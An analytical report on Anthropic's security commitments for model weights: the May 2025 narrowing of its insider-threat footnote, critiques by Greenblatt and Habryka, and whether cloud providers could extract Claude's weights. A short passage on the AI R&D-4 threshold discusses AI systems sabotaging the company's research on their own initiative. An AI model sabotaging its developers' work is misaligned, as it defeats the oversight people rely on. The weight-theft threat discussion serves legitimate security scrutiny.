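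Anthropic has built something similar for a different purpose. In the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) reported a prototype that runs on its live systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. This is meant to detect whether an attacker has secretly altered or replaced a model. As part of the project, Anthropic also began signing all text its models produce on internal systems, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic might be able to adapt the prototype to look for hidden data, but it has not said it plans to.

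### What Anthropic has said since

In both of its February 2026 reports, Anthropic said that the limits on outgoing data made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". This is a more modest claim than its May 2025 aim of making undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic no longer called the limits preliminary, but it didn't say that it had reached that aim.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the limits on outgoing data. Keeping the exact number secret is reasonable, because it would help a thief plan. But Anthropic could say whether stealing its largest model would take hours, days or months. That would tell the public a lot about how strong the limits are without helping a thief much.

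The February reports extended the description of two-party control from weights to "other sensitive resources", bringing it closer to the broader recommendation of July 2023. Both reports also attached a footnote to two-party control, whose content Anthropic removed "for public safety considerations". Two-party control was the only one of the ten listed security measures with such a footnote.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still listed both controls, but it withheld more than before. It left out caveats on six of the ten measures and did not identify which six. The controls may have developed more exceptions, or Anthropic may have examined them more thoroughly and recorded weaknesses that already existed. Either way, the short public descriptions leave out qualifications that Anthropic considers important.

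In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on "airgapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside world, and that limits on outgoing data were a step in this direction. A strict air gap would stop anyone from copying weights over the network, but it would also make ordinary work much harder, since researchers could no longer connect from their usual computers.

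In April 2026, Anthropic started a project to find out how much harder its main work would be under extreme security. It planned to simulate this work on a very small scale, with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical protection. The first phase was due in mid-May, but on 5 May the company postponed it to the end of September to work on more immediate security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might be developed.

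Anthropic sounded more confident in October. It had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It had started introducing some of these controls on its live systems and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical protection in the original plan, but in the same update it added goals for the physical security of data centers, which it said mattered more as it built its own.

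The October update doesn't explicitly withdraw the doubts from May, and the two statements may be about different things. Anthropic could isolate the servers that run its models long before it could move all its research and training behind an air gap. Servers that answer customers can't be completely cut off, because they have to send out answers, so they will still need a limit on outgoing data. But isolation could leave Anthropic far fewer connections to control.

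## Did the revision of 14 May 2025 weaken protection against insiders?

The revision weakened Anthropic's promise to protect model weights from insiders. The promise had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders who were working for a state or coerced by one. After the revision, it excluded all employees who could get access to the systems that handle the weights, and these employees are the best placed to steal a model. There is no public evidence that Anthropic loosened its security controls at the same time, and it appears to have followed its own procedure for amending the policy. But it made the change eight days before activating the standard, and it has not said whether its security would have met the old wording.

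### The old and new footnotes

Anthropic did not change the main text of the Security Standard. Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 all listed "internal employees" among the attackers Anthropic's security had to withstand, and limited this promise in a footnote. Anthropic kept the original footnote from version 2.0 word for word in version 2.1.

| Part of the footnote | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
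|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promises | Robust controls "to mitigate most insider risk" | Robust controls "to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Whom it leaves out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "basic" | Term not used | Someone without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems |
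| When protection will improve | During preparations for ASL-4 | During preparations for "higher security levels" |

The most important change is the new word "or". Under the old wording, an insider had to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state to fall outside the standard. Under the new wording, either is enough. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 200 can get access to the relevant systems. A foreign government has compromised five employees, two of whom have access and one of whom is highly skilled. The old footnote would exclude one person. The new one would exclude 203 people, because it covers everyone with access plus the three compromised employees without it.

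Anthropic also gave "sophisticated" an unusual meaning in version 2.2, where it depends only on access, not skill. An expert hacker in the finance department is a basic insider, while a trainee with permission to log in to a training cluster is a sophisticated one. This has some logic, because someone with a legitimate login has less need to break in. But a reader who learns that the standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" will probably think of trained spies rather than ordinary researchers.

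The change from "most" to "basic" in version 2.2 lets Anthropic keep its promise while ignoring employees who can reach the weights. "Most insider risk" was vague, but it referred to the total amount of risk, and those employees presumably account for much of that. Suppose 100 employees with access each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and 900 without access each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The people with access would then account for about 92% of the expected thefts, so Anthropic could not have dealt with most insider risk while ignoring them.

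The last change made little difference. Anthropic had committed to improving insider protection as part of its ASL-4 preparations, and it replaced this with a looser commitment about higher levels in general. ASL-4 security was still almost undefined, so readers could learn little from the old commitment about what protection to expect.

Anthropic did not adjust the rest of the policy to match. In the executive summary of version 2.2, Anthropic still described the test for ASL-3 security as "highly protected against non-state attackers". An employee who steals the weights to sell them is a non-state attacker, so someone who read only the summary would expect the standard to cover that theft.

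### Which employees the standard covers

The table shows how the change affects particular people. Besides the obvious cases, it includes a security expert without access, because skill is irrelevant under the new definition.

| Example | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager without access, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Security expert without access, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
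| Researcher who can request temporary access | Covered, within the limits of "most insider risk" | Not covered |
| Administrator with standing access | Covered, within the limits of "most insider risk" | Not covered |
| Employee without access, coerced by a state | Unclear, unless highly sophisticated and so excluded | Not covered |

An office manager without access to the model weights could help someone steal them by plugging an infected storage device into a researcher's computer or letting an accomplice into the building at night. Anthropic still has to protect the weights against such attacks.

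The clearest example of what changed is a researcher whose job sometimes requires the weights. Her requests for them look normal, and she knows which explanations her colleagues will believe. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to resist her if she decided to copy a model, but version 2.2 removed that requirement.

Administrators were a harder case from the beginning, because someone who runs the systems may be able to switch off the controls or delete the logs, and few companies can fully protect themselves against such a person. Given the word "most", Anthropic could have argued that a handful of administrators were part of the remaining risk. That argument would have been much weaker for all the researchers who could request access, presumably a larger group.

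The old policy was inconsistent about the coerced employee. The footnote excluded her only if she was highly sophisticated, but the main text of version 2.0 already excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and gave "insider compromise" as an example of their methods. On that reading, she was out of scope whatever her skills. The part of the revision about state-compromised insiders therefore mostly removed a contradiction, and the substantive change was the part about access.

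The exclusion of coerced employees may also matter little in practice. If a foreign intelligence service threatens the office manager's family to make her plug in an infected device, the standard does not cover the attack. But she might plug in the same device for a criminal gang, and Anthropic's computers have to block it in either case.

### Where the definition is unclear

Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights", and the share of employees who fall outside the standard depends on what the phrase means. It could refer to:

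- only the storage that holds the weights and the servers that load them;
- any research cluster where staff run experiments directly on a model;
- every system that runs a model, including the chat products that employees use for everyday work.

Anthropic can't have meant the widest reading, because it would make every employee who uses Claude a sophisticated insider, and the promise about basic insiders would protect against almost nobody. But the text doesn't make clear which of the narrower readings is right.

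Several jobs are hard to classify. An engineer might write software for the servers without ever logging in to them. A technician might manage the laptops of people who do have access. A researcher might work only with the weights of a small, harmless model, and the definition isn't limited to models that need ASL-3 protection. Any of them could count as a basic or a sophisticated insider, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets "access", "systems" and "model weights".

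The two definitions also overlap. A researcher who can request temporary access but doesn't have it today fits both: she is a basic insider because she has neither persistent nor time-limited access, and a sophisticated one because she can request it. Anthropic surely meant to put her in the sophisticated group, since the words "can request" would otherwise have no purpose. The size of that group therefore depends on who can make a request. Probably only certain roles qualify, but Anthropic's activation report described the approval system as applying to "any employee needing access to model weights". If that means every employee may apply, nearly everyone could count as sophisticated.

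The policy requires Anthropic to resist organized cybercrime but not sophisticated insiders, and it doesn't specify which rule applies if a criminal gang bribes a researcher with access to a model to copy it. The meaning of "insider" is also disputed. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka argues that the standard covers corporate spies at the companies that host Claude. His argument depends partly on whether those companies' staff count as insiders.

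Under this definition, the security rule becomes easier to satisfy as more employees get access to the weights, when it should normally become harder. Each employee given access no longer counts as a basic insider, so on paper Anthropic has one fewer person to protect the weights from. A company that gave everyone access would have no basic insiders left and would satisfy the footnote trivially. Anthropic has good reasons not to do this, and elsewhere in the standard it expects to minimize access to the weights.

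### Anthropic's reason for the change

On its policy updates page, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" and noted that it had amended a footnote. In the changelog on the last page of the policy, it explained the change by arguing that the threats ASL-3 security is meant to address "do not warrant protection against either group", meaning sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. It made a separate argument for each of the two thresholds that require the standard.

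For weapons, Anthropic argued that its threat models involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen through a reliable universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few of its staff could steal a model, and that such a small group makes little difference to the danger.

For AI research, Anthropic argued that the danger at AI R&D-4 is AI systems inside the company sabotaging its work on their own initiative, a threat that generally doesn't involve theft.

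#### Weapons: does the number of users matter more than theft?

The argument about numbers has some force. Making a biological weapon is difficult, and most people who try will fail even with help. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. One dishonest employee who steals a model and keeps it to himself then adds almost nothing to the risk. If a jailbreak spreads and 10,000 people each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

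But even if few people could steal the weights, many could end up using them. An employee could post the weights online or sell them to someone who does, and that single theft would give as many people access as a jailbreak would. When the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, they spread quickly.

A leaked model would also stay available for much longer than a jailbreak, because Anthropic can't patch the copies. People could keep using the copies for years, with better tools as those were developed.

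Anthropic made much the same point eight days later in its activation report, explaining that stolen weights could give attackers "persistent and unfettered access", which would allow the long series of harmful exchanges its threat model focuses on. It had concluded from talks with biosecurity experts that AI would mainly help with slow processes that require repeated conversations. A thief with a private copy can have as many of these conversations as he likes, without having to finish before Anthropic notices, as a jailbreak user must.

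The report also shows that Anthropic was less sure of the facts than the changelog implies. The company was still studying how long someone would need access to a model to gain a real advantage and how many potential attackers there were. Both answers affect whether a jailbreak or a theft is the bigger danger.

A larger problem is that the argument about jailbreaks applies to any thief, not only employees. If theft matters little compared with jailbreaks, it matters little whoever the thief is, yet Anthropic kept hacktivists and organized criminals in scope. Only the fact that few employees are capable of the theft could justify treating insiders differently.

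The number of employees with access is reasonable to consider, but Anthropic didn't publish it. If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 2% a year with 200 employees and about 18% with 2,000. Whether the risk is negligible also depends on how carefully the company chooses who gets access, which readers don't know either.

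An Anthropic employee later defended the exclusion in an online discussion about cloud companies, arguing that a public commitment would add relatively little because Anthropic already has selfish reasons to keep the group with access small and well vetted. That is plausible, because the weights are among the company's most valuable property. But a company protects its property only until further protection costs more than the loss it prevents, and Anthropic would not bear most of the harm from a biological attack. The main purpose of a safety commitment is to secure the extra protection that harm to others justifies.

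The same employee thought the main danger at this level came from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough. Anthropic describes ASL-2 security in almost the same terms, saying it "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". If the employee is right, Claude Opus 4 hardly needed the ASL-3 Security Standard. This was one person's view, not company policy, but it suggests that at least some people at Anthropic saw weight theft as a fairly small part of the weapons risk.

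#### AI research: is sabotage the only danger?

The argument that the danger from AI research doesn't depend on theft fits poorly with the rest of the policy. The only standard the policy requires at AI R&D-4 is the Security Standard, which protects against theft. Anthropic deals with sabotage separately, through the written case about models that pursue unintended goals.

One possible answer is that Anthropic defines security standards to include protection against tampering as well as theft, and controls that stop outsiders from stealing a model might also stop them from secretly changing it. But including tampering makes the exclusion of trusted insiders harder to defend. An AI system that does a junior researcher's job would need some of that researcher's access, and if it turned to sabotage, it would resemble a dishonest employee with valid permissions. A second person's approval and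 careful code review help against both, so a company worried about such systems has an extra reason to require these controls.

Theft itself could also be dangerous at this level. A researcher who left for a rival could take a model able to do junior research work cheaply, around the clock and in many copies, and the rival might be less careful about safety. Anthropic wrote only that the threat "generally" does not depend on theft, which leaves room for exceptions like this one, but it didn't explain why they were too small to matter.

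### Does the argument about states also apply to insiders?

The ASL-3 standard excludes states that target Anthropic because the company expects its models to add little to the harm those states can already do. This reasoning also applies reasonably well to an employee who steals a model for a state, since the state receives the model and already has its own experts. As noted earlier, though, the state could leak the model or pass it on.

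It doesn't apply to an employee acting alone. A machine learning engineer may know a great deal about AI but nothing about viruses. Anthropic assesses CBRN-3 by how much a model would help people who have basic scientific training, funding and up to a year, but no initial expertise. Many of its engineers fit that description, so a model at the threshold would, by definition, help them significantly.

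The reasoning is weaker still when an employee steals for a criminal or terrorist group. The group is in scope because the model would make it more dangerous, and that is equally true whether it hacks into Anthropic or pays someone who works there. The two kinds of theft differ in how hard they are to prevent.

In its changelog, Anthropic bases its argument on the number of users and employees, and never argues that a model would add little to what insiders can do. It promised further testing to confirm its assumption about states, but did not promise to test its assumption about insiders.

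A better argument for the exclusion would have been that someone with legitimate access is very hard to stop without slowing everyone's work, and that the strictest measures might not be worth it for a model that may not have reached a threshold. Anthropic did not make this argument in the changelog.

### Greenblatt's criticism and the replies

On 23 May 2025, the day after activation, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, publicly criticized the change. He welcomed the new protections but objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its own requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

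His main concern was the size of the excluded group. Outsiders didn't know how many employees could get access to the relevant systems. He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, and that this could be a large share of the staff. If so, the required level of security might have dropped a great deal.

He also doubted that Anthropic could ignore these employees and still be highly protected against organized cybercrime, because criminals typically hack an insider and then use that person's access. The policy still requires Anthropic to keep out a criminal who takes over a researcher's account, but the company's systems receive the same requests from the same account whether the researcher or the criminal is using it. A company that stopped trying to limit what trusted accounts can do would be exposed to both.

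He also argued that employees who understand security can judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the old wording, a researcher who found that she could steal them had good grounds to report a violation. The revised standard isn't meant to stop her, so the same discovery no longer shows that anything is wrong. The revision therefore removed one of the simplest violations that staff could have reported anonymously to Anthropic.

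Greenblatt was more worried about future models than about Claude Opus 4. He guessed that the models of the time would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if nobody took precautions, but he did not think a temporary dip in security for Opus 4 was a very big deal. He had some sympathy for the view that security matters less for the weapons threshold. His strongest objection was that ASL-3 security must be good enough for every model between AI R&D-4 and the next threshold, which he feared might include models that could make AI progress about five times faster.

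He also gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes. He thought most other companies had worse safety policies, and that two rival models of the time were about as likely as Opus 4 to be dangerous enough for ASL-3 but had much weaker protection.

The replies were more about trust than about the footnote. One reader wrote that the episode confirmed the cynical view that a company will change such a policy whenever it gets in the way of a release. The same reader conceded that a company planning to do this would be unlikely to keep a public page of its changes.

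Greenblatt only partly agreed. He believed Anthropic's employees took the policy seriously, and he didn't expect clear, deliberate breaches of its procedures. He expected that where the rules left room for judgment, the leadership would do what it thought best, if necessary by editing the policy in ways it could defend. He still thought security requirements set in advance could be useful, because people can measure the company against them even when it misses the deadline.

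Another commenter asked why a company that invests so much in safety would hold back on security. Greenblatt answered that strong protection against insiders can seriously slow research. In the strictest version, a randomly chosen colleague would have to inspect all the code and commands in detail every time a researcher wanted to do something unusual with the weights, and the office and the data center would have no internet access. He thought it was defensible not to demand this for the weapons threshold, but considered the bar too low for AI R&D-4.

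### Did the weights become less safe?

Amending the footnote did not by itself change Anthropic's security, which depends on what its systems and staff do. Nothing Anthropic published in May 2025 suggests that it removed a control when it made the amendment.

Anthropic had probably not given up on protecting against insiders, since some of its controls are aimed at the employees it had just taken out of scope. Two-party control applies to the people who can request access to the weights, and normally only they and the administrators can be subject to it. In October 2024, Anthropic had also planned simulated insider attacks and a program that rewards staff for reporting risks. The activation report includes coerced employees among the methods of attack it considered, and it requires partner companies to have protections against insiders.

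The weights may therefore have been better protected against dishonest researchers on 22 May than a month earlier, even though Anthropic had promised less. Outsiders can't confirm this without test results from before and after the change.

The revision removed a minimum requirement for protection against insiders. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would have had trouble meeting its promise if it had dropped two-party control for researchers. Under version 2.2, it could drop that control without breaking its promise about insiders, as long as it still kept out criminals who hijack accounts.

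The change affects how to assess the work that Anthropic reported as unfinished at activation, when it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Suppose an administrator could get around the approval system because an old tool required it. Under the old footnote, the administrator was a possible thief, so the bypass would have counted against Anthropic's claim to meet the standard. Under the new one, the bypass counts only as a weakness that an outsider might exploit.

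The new definition also suggests that some employees still had standing access. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. Seven months later, it defined sophisticated insiders partly as people with persistent access to systems that process the weights. The two statements are compatible, because access to a system doesn't always include access to the weights on it, but Anthropic evidently thought the category was worth mentioning.

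### Did Anthropic follow a proper process?

Version 2.1 was in force when Anthropic made the change. Under its rules, Anthropic had to do the following:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change.
2. The board of directors approves it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. The company publishes the new version before it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

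The public record is consistent with this. Anthropic published version 2.2 with a changelog that gives the old exclusion, the new one and the reason for the change. It also posted a marked-up copy of the changes. Neither the changelog nor the update page mentions the board's vote, but the rules didn't require Anthropic to announce it, and there is no evidence that Anthropic bypassed the board.

Anthropic was more open about this change than about another that drew criticism the same week. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without keeping an early promise about ASL-4. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the dropped promise in a marked-up document linked from its update page, but had not highlighted it on the page itself. For the insider revision, Anthropic stated plainly on that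 page whom the standard no longer covers.

"Quietly" still fairly describes the timing. Anthropic's rules set no minimum notice period. The change took effect only eight days before the company relied on it, which left outsiders little time to notice and question it. The activation report refers readers to version 2.2 for the difference between basic and sophisticated insiders but doesn't mention that the distinction was new.

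The policy lets Anthropic lower safeguards when a competitor goes ahead without them, but using that clause comes with public obligations. Anthropic didn't use it for this revision, because it argued that the old protection was unnecessary, not that a competitor had made it pointless. But the clause does little to restrain the company, because Anthropic can lower the same safeguards through an ordinary amendment.

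The most serious question about the process is whether Anthropic complied with its policy before 14 May. Greenblatt suspected that its security met the new standard but not the old one, since he saw no other obvious reason to change the wording so late. The answer depends on when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, because the requirement applied from then on.

If Anthropic reached this conclusion before 14 May, the old footnote applied for a time, and Anthropic had to meet it or use interim measures that gave the same assurance. It may have done so. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might have had temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or that a late security review, which the policy did not require, might have found a problem.

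If Anthropic decided on or after 14 May that it needed to meet the standard, only the new footnote applied. But the decision would then have come within about a week of the launch, and just after the company had relaxed one of the standard's requirements.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that, while preparing to release Opus 4, it had "proactively decided" to launch the model under ASL-3. A voluntary decision to use stronger protections doesn't by itself start the obligation, so this statement doesn't show when the old footnote would have become binding. The late change doesn't prove a violation either. A company preparing its first Safeguards Report has to read the standard closely, and may discover only then that a footnote is inconsistent or requires more than the company intended.

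Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the date of its decision about Opus 4 and stating whether its controls met version 2.1 on that day, and neither disclosure would help anyone steal the model's weights.

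## Has Anthropic met the standard it set?

Anthropic's leadership decided that the company had met the standard, and outsiders can't fully check that decision. The most detailed argument against that decision concerns the cloud companies that run Claude. The critics have the better case on the wording of version 2.2 of the policy, because Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams and made no clear exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It is harder to tell whether such a team could take the model's weights.

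### The argument about cloud companies

Oliver Habryka set out the argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same text one or two months earlier, and Zach Stein-Perlman had already raised the issue in public. Habryka starts from the point that weights are no safer than the computers that hold them, and reasons as follows:

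1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, which includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights run in many of these companies' ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive approved it, a team from one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.
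5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against these teams, and is breaking its policy.

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not claim that anyone had stolen anything.

He also didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless. He had long considered its security commitments unrealistically strict. He also wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, because a company may hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that its rivals can steal. He mainly wanted to show that people shouldn't rely on the policy to predict what Anthropic will do.

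### Does the promise cover spies at a cloud company?

Most of the dispute was about the first step. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who defended the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, replied that the 14 May revision had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. His reply holds only if people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as insiders, because the revision did not change the promise about outside spies.

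The policy documents mostly support Habryka. In version 2.2, Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and in the changelog it justified the exclusion by saying that only a small number of "employees" might be capable of theft. Its ASL-2 standard covers suppliers under "supply chain" and insider risk under "workforce". In the activation report, Anthropic classed attacks on cloud providers as supply chain attacks.

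A cloud company is therefore a supplier under the policy, and its employees are not Anthropic's insiders. If one of those employees steals the weights on an executive's orders, the theft would naturally be called corporate espionage, which is in scope.

To support his broader reading, Karnofsky cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorized access pose similar problems whoever employs them. Another commenter found one passage in the RAND report on model weights that gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are others. But almost everywhere else, the report mentions only employees. Security professionals can evidently use "insider" in the wider sense, but a reader of this policy would have little reason to read it that way.

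Habryka had discussed the question with between five and 15 people and said that nobody outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's reading natural. He also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, and their answers supported his view. This is weak evidence because he chose the people and worded the questions. He estimated a 75% chance that a neutral judge would side with him.

Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka and the people he asked had assumed 50 to 100, but he estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

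In that answer, Karnofsky had been thinking of people who are allowed to access the weights, but the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". A technician who replaces broken parts in a server has access to such a system but isn't allowed to access the weights. Karnofsky wrote that he had asked around and still didn't know why the policy used this wording.

His clarification brought many cloud employees back into scope, and Habryka concluded that his accusation stood. Karnofsky then took a different position, saying he had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights. He added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

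| Person at a cloud company | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Technician who can touch the servers but may not access the weights | In scope | In scope, and Anthropic is protected |
| Engineer with authorized access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope, as a sophisticated insider |
| Executive who orders a theft | In scope | Unclear, and may depend on whether the executive has authorized access |

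Anthropic could also cite the standard's exclusion of about ten non-state groups with a state's resources and the skill to build new attacks. Habryka replied that the theft he described wouldn't need such an attack. This doesn't rule out the defense, because the exclusion depends on what a group can do, and three of the richest technology companies in the world might well qualify.

His other reply was better. If Amazon and Google are on the list, many other organizations with similar skills should be too, and the total would be well above ten. Anthropic has not named the ten groups, so outsiders can't check. But a company that meant to exclude its hosting partners would probably have mentioned them.

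### What Anthropic requires of its partners

Anthropic's security criteria also apply to its partners' environments, so it cannot dismiss a theft from Amazon's building as Amazon's problem. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, accepted this in his reply to Habryka. He wrote that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, that cloud environments were "no different", and that it had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

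Clinton's statement is compatible with Karnofsky's first answer, because Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere and exclude the same attackers everywhere. So Habryka asked Clinton whether he was confident that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights, even with support from senior executives. A yes would have satisfied Habryka on his main argument. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May revision dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record. In that reply, Clinton treated the attack as outside the promise but did not say that it would fail.

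The activation report named nine controls that partners must have:

- multi-factor authentication;
- code review by more than one person;
- access based on job role;
- checks that nobody has tampered with the software;
- separation from other systems;
- protection against insiders;
- logs for later audits;
- penetration testing;
- approval of access for model deployments.

These controls help against a technician acting alone, but much less against theft by the cloud company itself, because its managers appoint the people who approve requests and its staff maintain the logs. The list doesn't mention physical security, encryption or limits on outgoing data, the controls that matter most in Habryka's scenario. The list may be incomplete, though, so partners may have to provide those too.

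Version 2.2 also required the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major deployment contracts for consistency with the policy. Someone at Anthropic should therefore have compared the Microsoft agreement with the Security Standard, but the policy didn't require the company to publish the result.

### Could a cloud company take the weights?

Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions, and Habryka inferred from this that the weights are in a large number of data centers. The true number may be lower, since requests from one region could be handled by servers in another, but a thief would need to steal the weights from only one data center.

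He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras at these sites, or access logs that the host couldn't alter. A host might change a few log entries, or redirect the setup of a new Claude server to a machine that its spies controlled.

Encryption determines whether the spies could then read the weights. A company can encrypt weights in storage or while they travel over a network, but a chip normally needs the decrypted weights to run the model. Keeping them secret while the model runs, called encryption in use, is much harder.

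Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which appeared less than a month after the company activated ASL-3, describes a possible solution that it was developing:

1. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called the loader, which runs apart from the rest of the server's software.
2. A security chip records each stage of the machine's startup and produces a digital fingerprint of the result.
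3. A separate server checks the fingerprint and releases the decryption key only if the machine is running approved code.
4. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, the specialized chip that runs the model.

With this design, an attacker who takes over the rest of the server's software still can't read the weights. The weak point is the last step, sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator. Anthropic wrote that the features for this were not yet "well established" and that, until they were, it would "rely on our compute providers" to secure the data center and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several users.

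Anthropic's June 2025 account is the best evidence for Habryka's fourth step. Anthropic said it depended on the cloud companies for physical security, and in Habryka's scenario a cloud company is the attacker. But the account doesn't show that the theft would be easy. Anthropic was describing early research, its partners may have had other defenses, and Habryka published his argument five months later.

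One commenter defended the cloud companies by pointing to Nitro, the system underlying the servers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Amazon designed Nitro so that no employee, however senior, has a technical means of accessing customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would allow such access. An executive with physical access to a server therefore can't necessarily read the data on it.

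Habryka agreed that walking up to a machine isn't enough, but said that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He guessed that a "mildly sophisticated" team could read the weights from a typical rack of servers running Claude.

The commenter and Habryka had different attackers in mind. Nitro is meant to stop individual employees from abusing their position. In Habryka's scenario, the thief is the company that designed the system and may know how to change it. NCC Group's review is still the strongest independent evidence in the thread, though it covers only one of the three companies.

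Amazon has since made stronger claims about Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude and other models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a newer system for running these models, which also gives Amazon's staff no technical means of access. AWS's 2026 statement *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* claims that Mantle provides "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights".

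These are a supplier's claims about its own product. One detail in the Mantle post also supports Habryka's doubts about oversight. To protect customers' privacy, AWS runs the models in an account that the models' developers cannot enter. This presumably limits how closely Anthropic can monitor its weights there and makes it rely more on Amazon's controls.

Habryka added a more serious accusation about Microsoft in a postscript. He had heard that its data centers were much less secure than Amazon's and Google's, and guessed that many groups without a state's resources could now steal Claude's weights from them. Anthropic could not rely on its definition of an insider to answer this accusation, because the standard clearly covers ordinary criminal hackers. But Habryka's only evidence was Microsoft's reputation, and he wrote that he was "really not confident" in the claim. Clinton's assurance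 about cloud environments contradicts it, but that assurance also lacks published evidence.

### What does "highly protected" mean?

Some people who replied questioned whether anyone would attempt such a theft. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve a theft with AI at its current level. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued on Twitter that the theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain.

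Habryka answered that Volkswagen executives had taken a similar risk, with less to win, when the company cheated on emissions tests. He also gave an example of when theft might pay. If 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude raises its chance of having it by ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft pays on average only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of that value. This calculation leaves out Hodak's point about prison sentences for the people making the decision.

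Habryka has the better argument about compliance. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against "attempts at stealing model weights", which suggests that the test is what would happen if someone tried. A shop with an unlocked door isn't highly protected against burglars just because burglary is a crime. Version 2.2 of the policy also defined attackers by type and didn't limit the promise to those with a strong motive.

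Anthropic could still argue that it promised protection only against "most attackers", since only three of the world's many corporate espionage teams would work for the companies that host Claude. But, as Habryka pointed out, these companies have more use for the weights than Toyota would. They also have the best access, so a promise that excludes them is much weaker than it sounds.

The two sides were closer on the practical danger. Karnofsky, whose main worry was small-scale terrorism, saw no appreciable extra risk from theft by a cloud company at this level of AI. Google, for instance, already develops advanced models and would not need Claude to learn about biological weapons. Habryka called this view reasonable but wanted Anthropic to state it openly in the policy, so that readers would not expect protection the company wasn't trying to provide.

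His "probably" depends on three uncertain claims. He was 75% confident that a neutral judge would accept his definition of an insider. If he were also 75% confident that the exclusion of ten groups doesn't apply and 75% confident that a team could extract the weights, and the three claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). To get above 50%, he would need to be about 82% sure of each of the other two. That seems reasonable for the exclusion, but outsiders have little basis for such confidence that a team could extract the weights.

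### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare the policy's wording with what Anthropic's employees have written about it, but they can't inspect the servers, the contracts or the Safeguards Report.

| Question | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are employees of cloud companies in scope? | The policy's text and differing answers from Anthropic's staff | A definition of "insider" in the policy |
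| Do partners have the required controls? | A list of nine controls and Clinton's assurance | An auditor's conclusion for each partner |
| Could a cloud company read the weights? | Anthropic's research and Amazon's claims, with one outside review of Nitro | A test in which experts with physical access try to extract weights from a working server |

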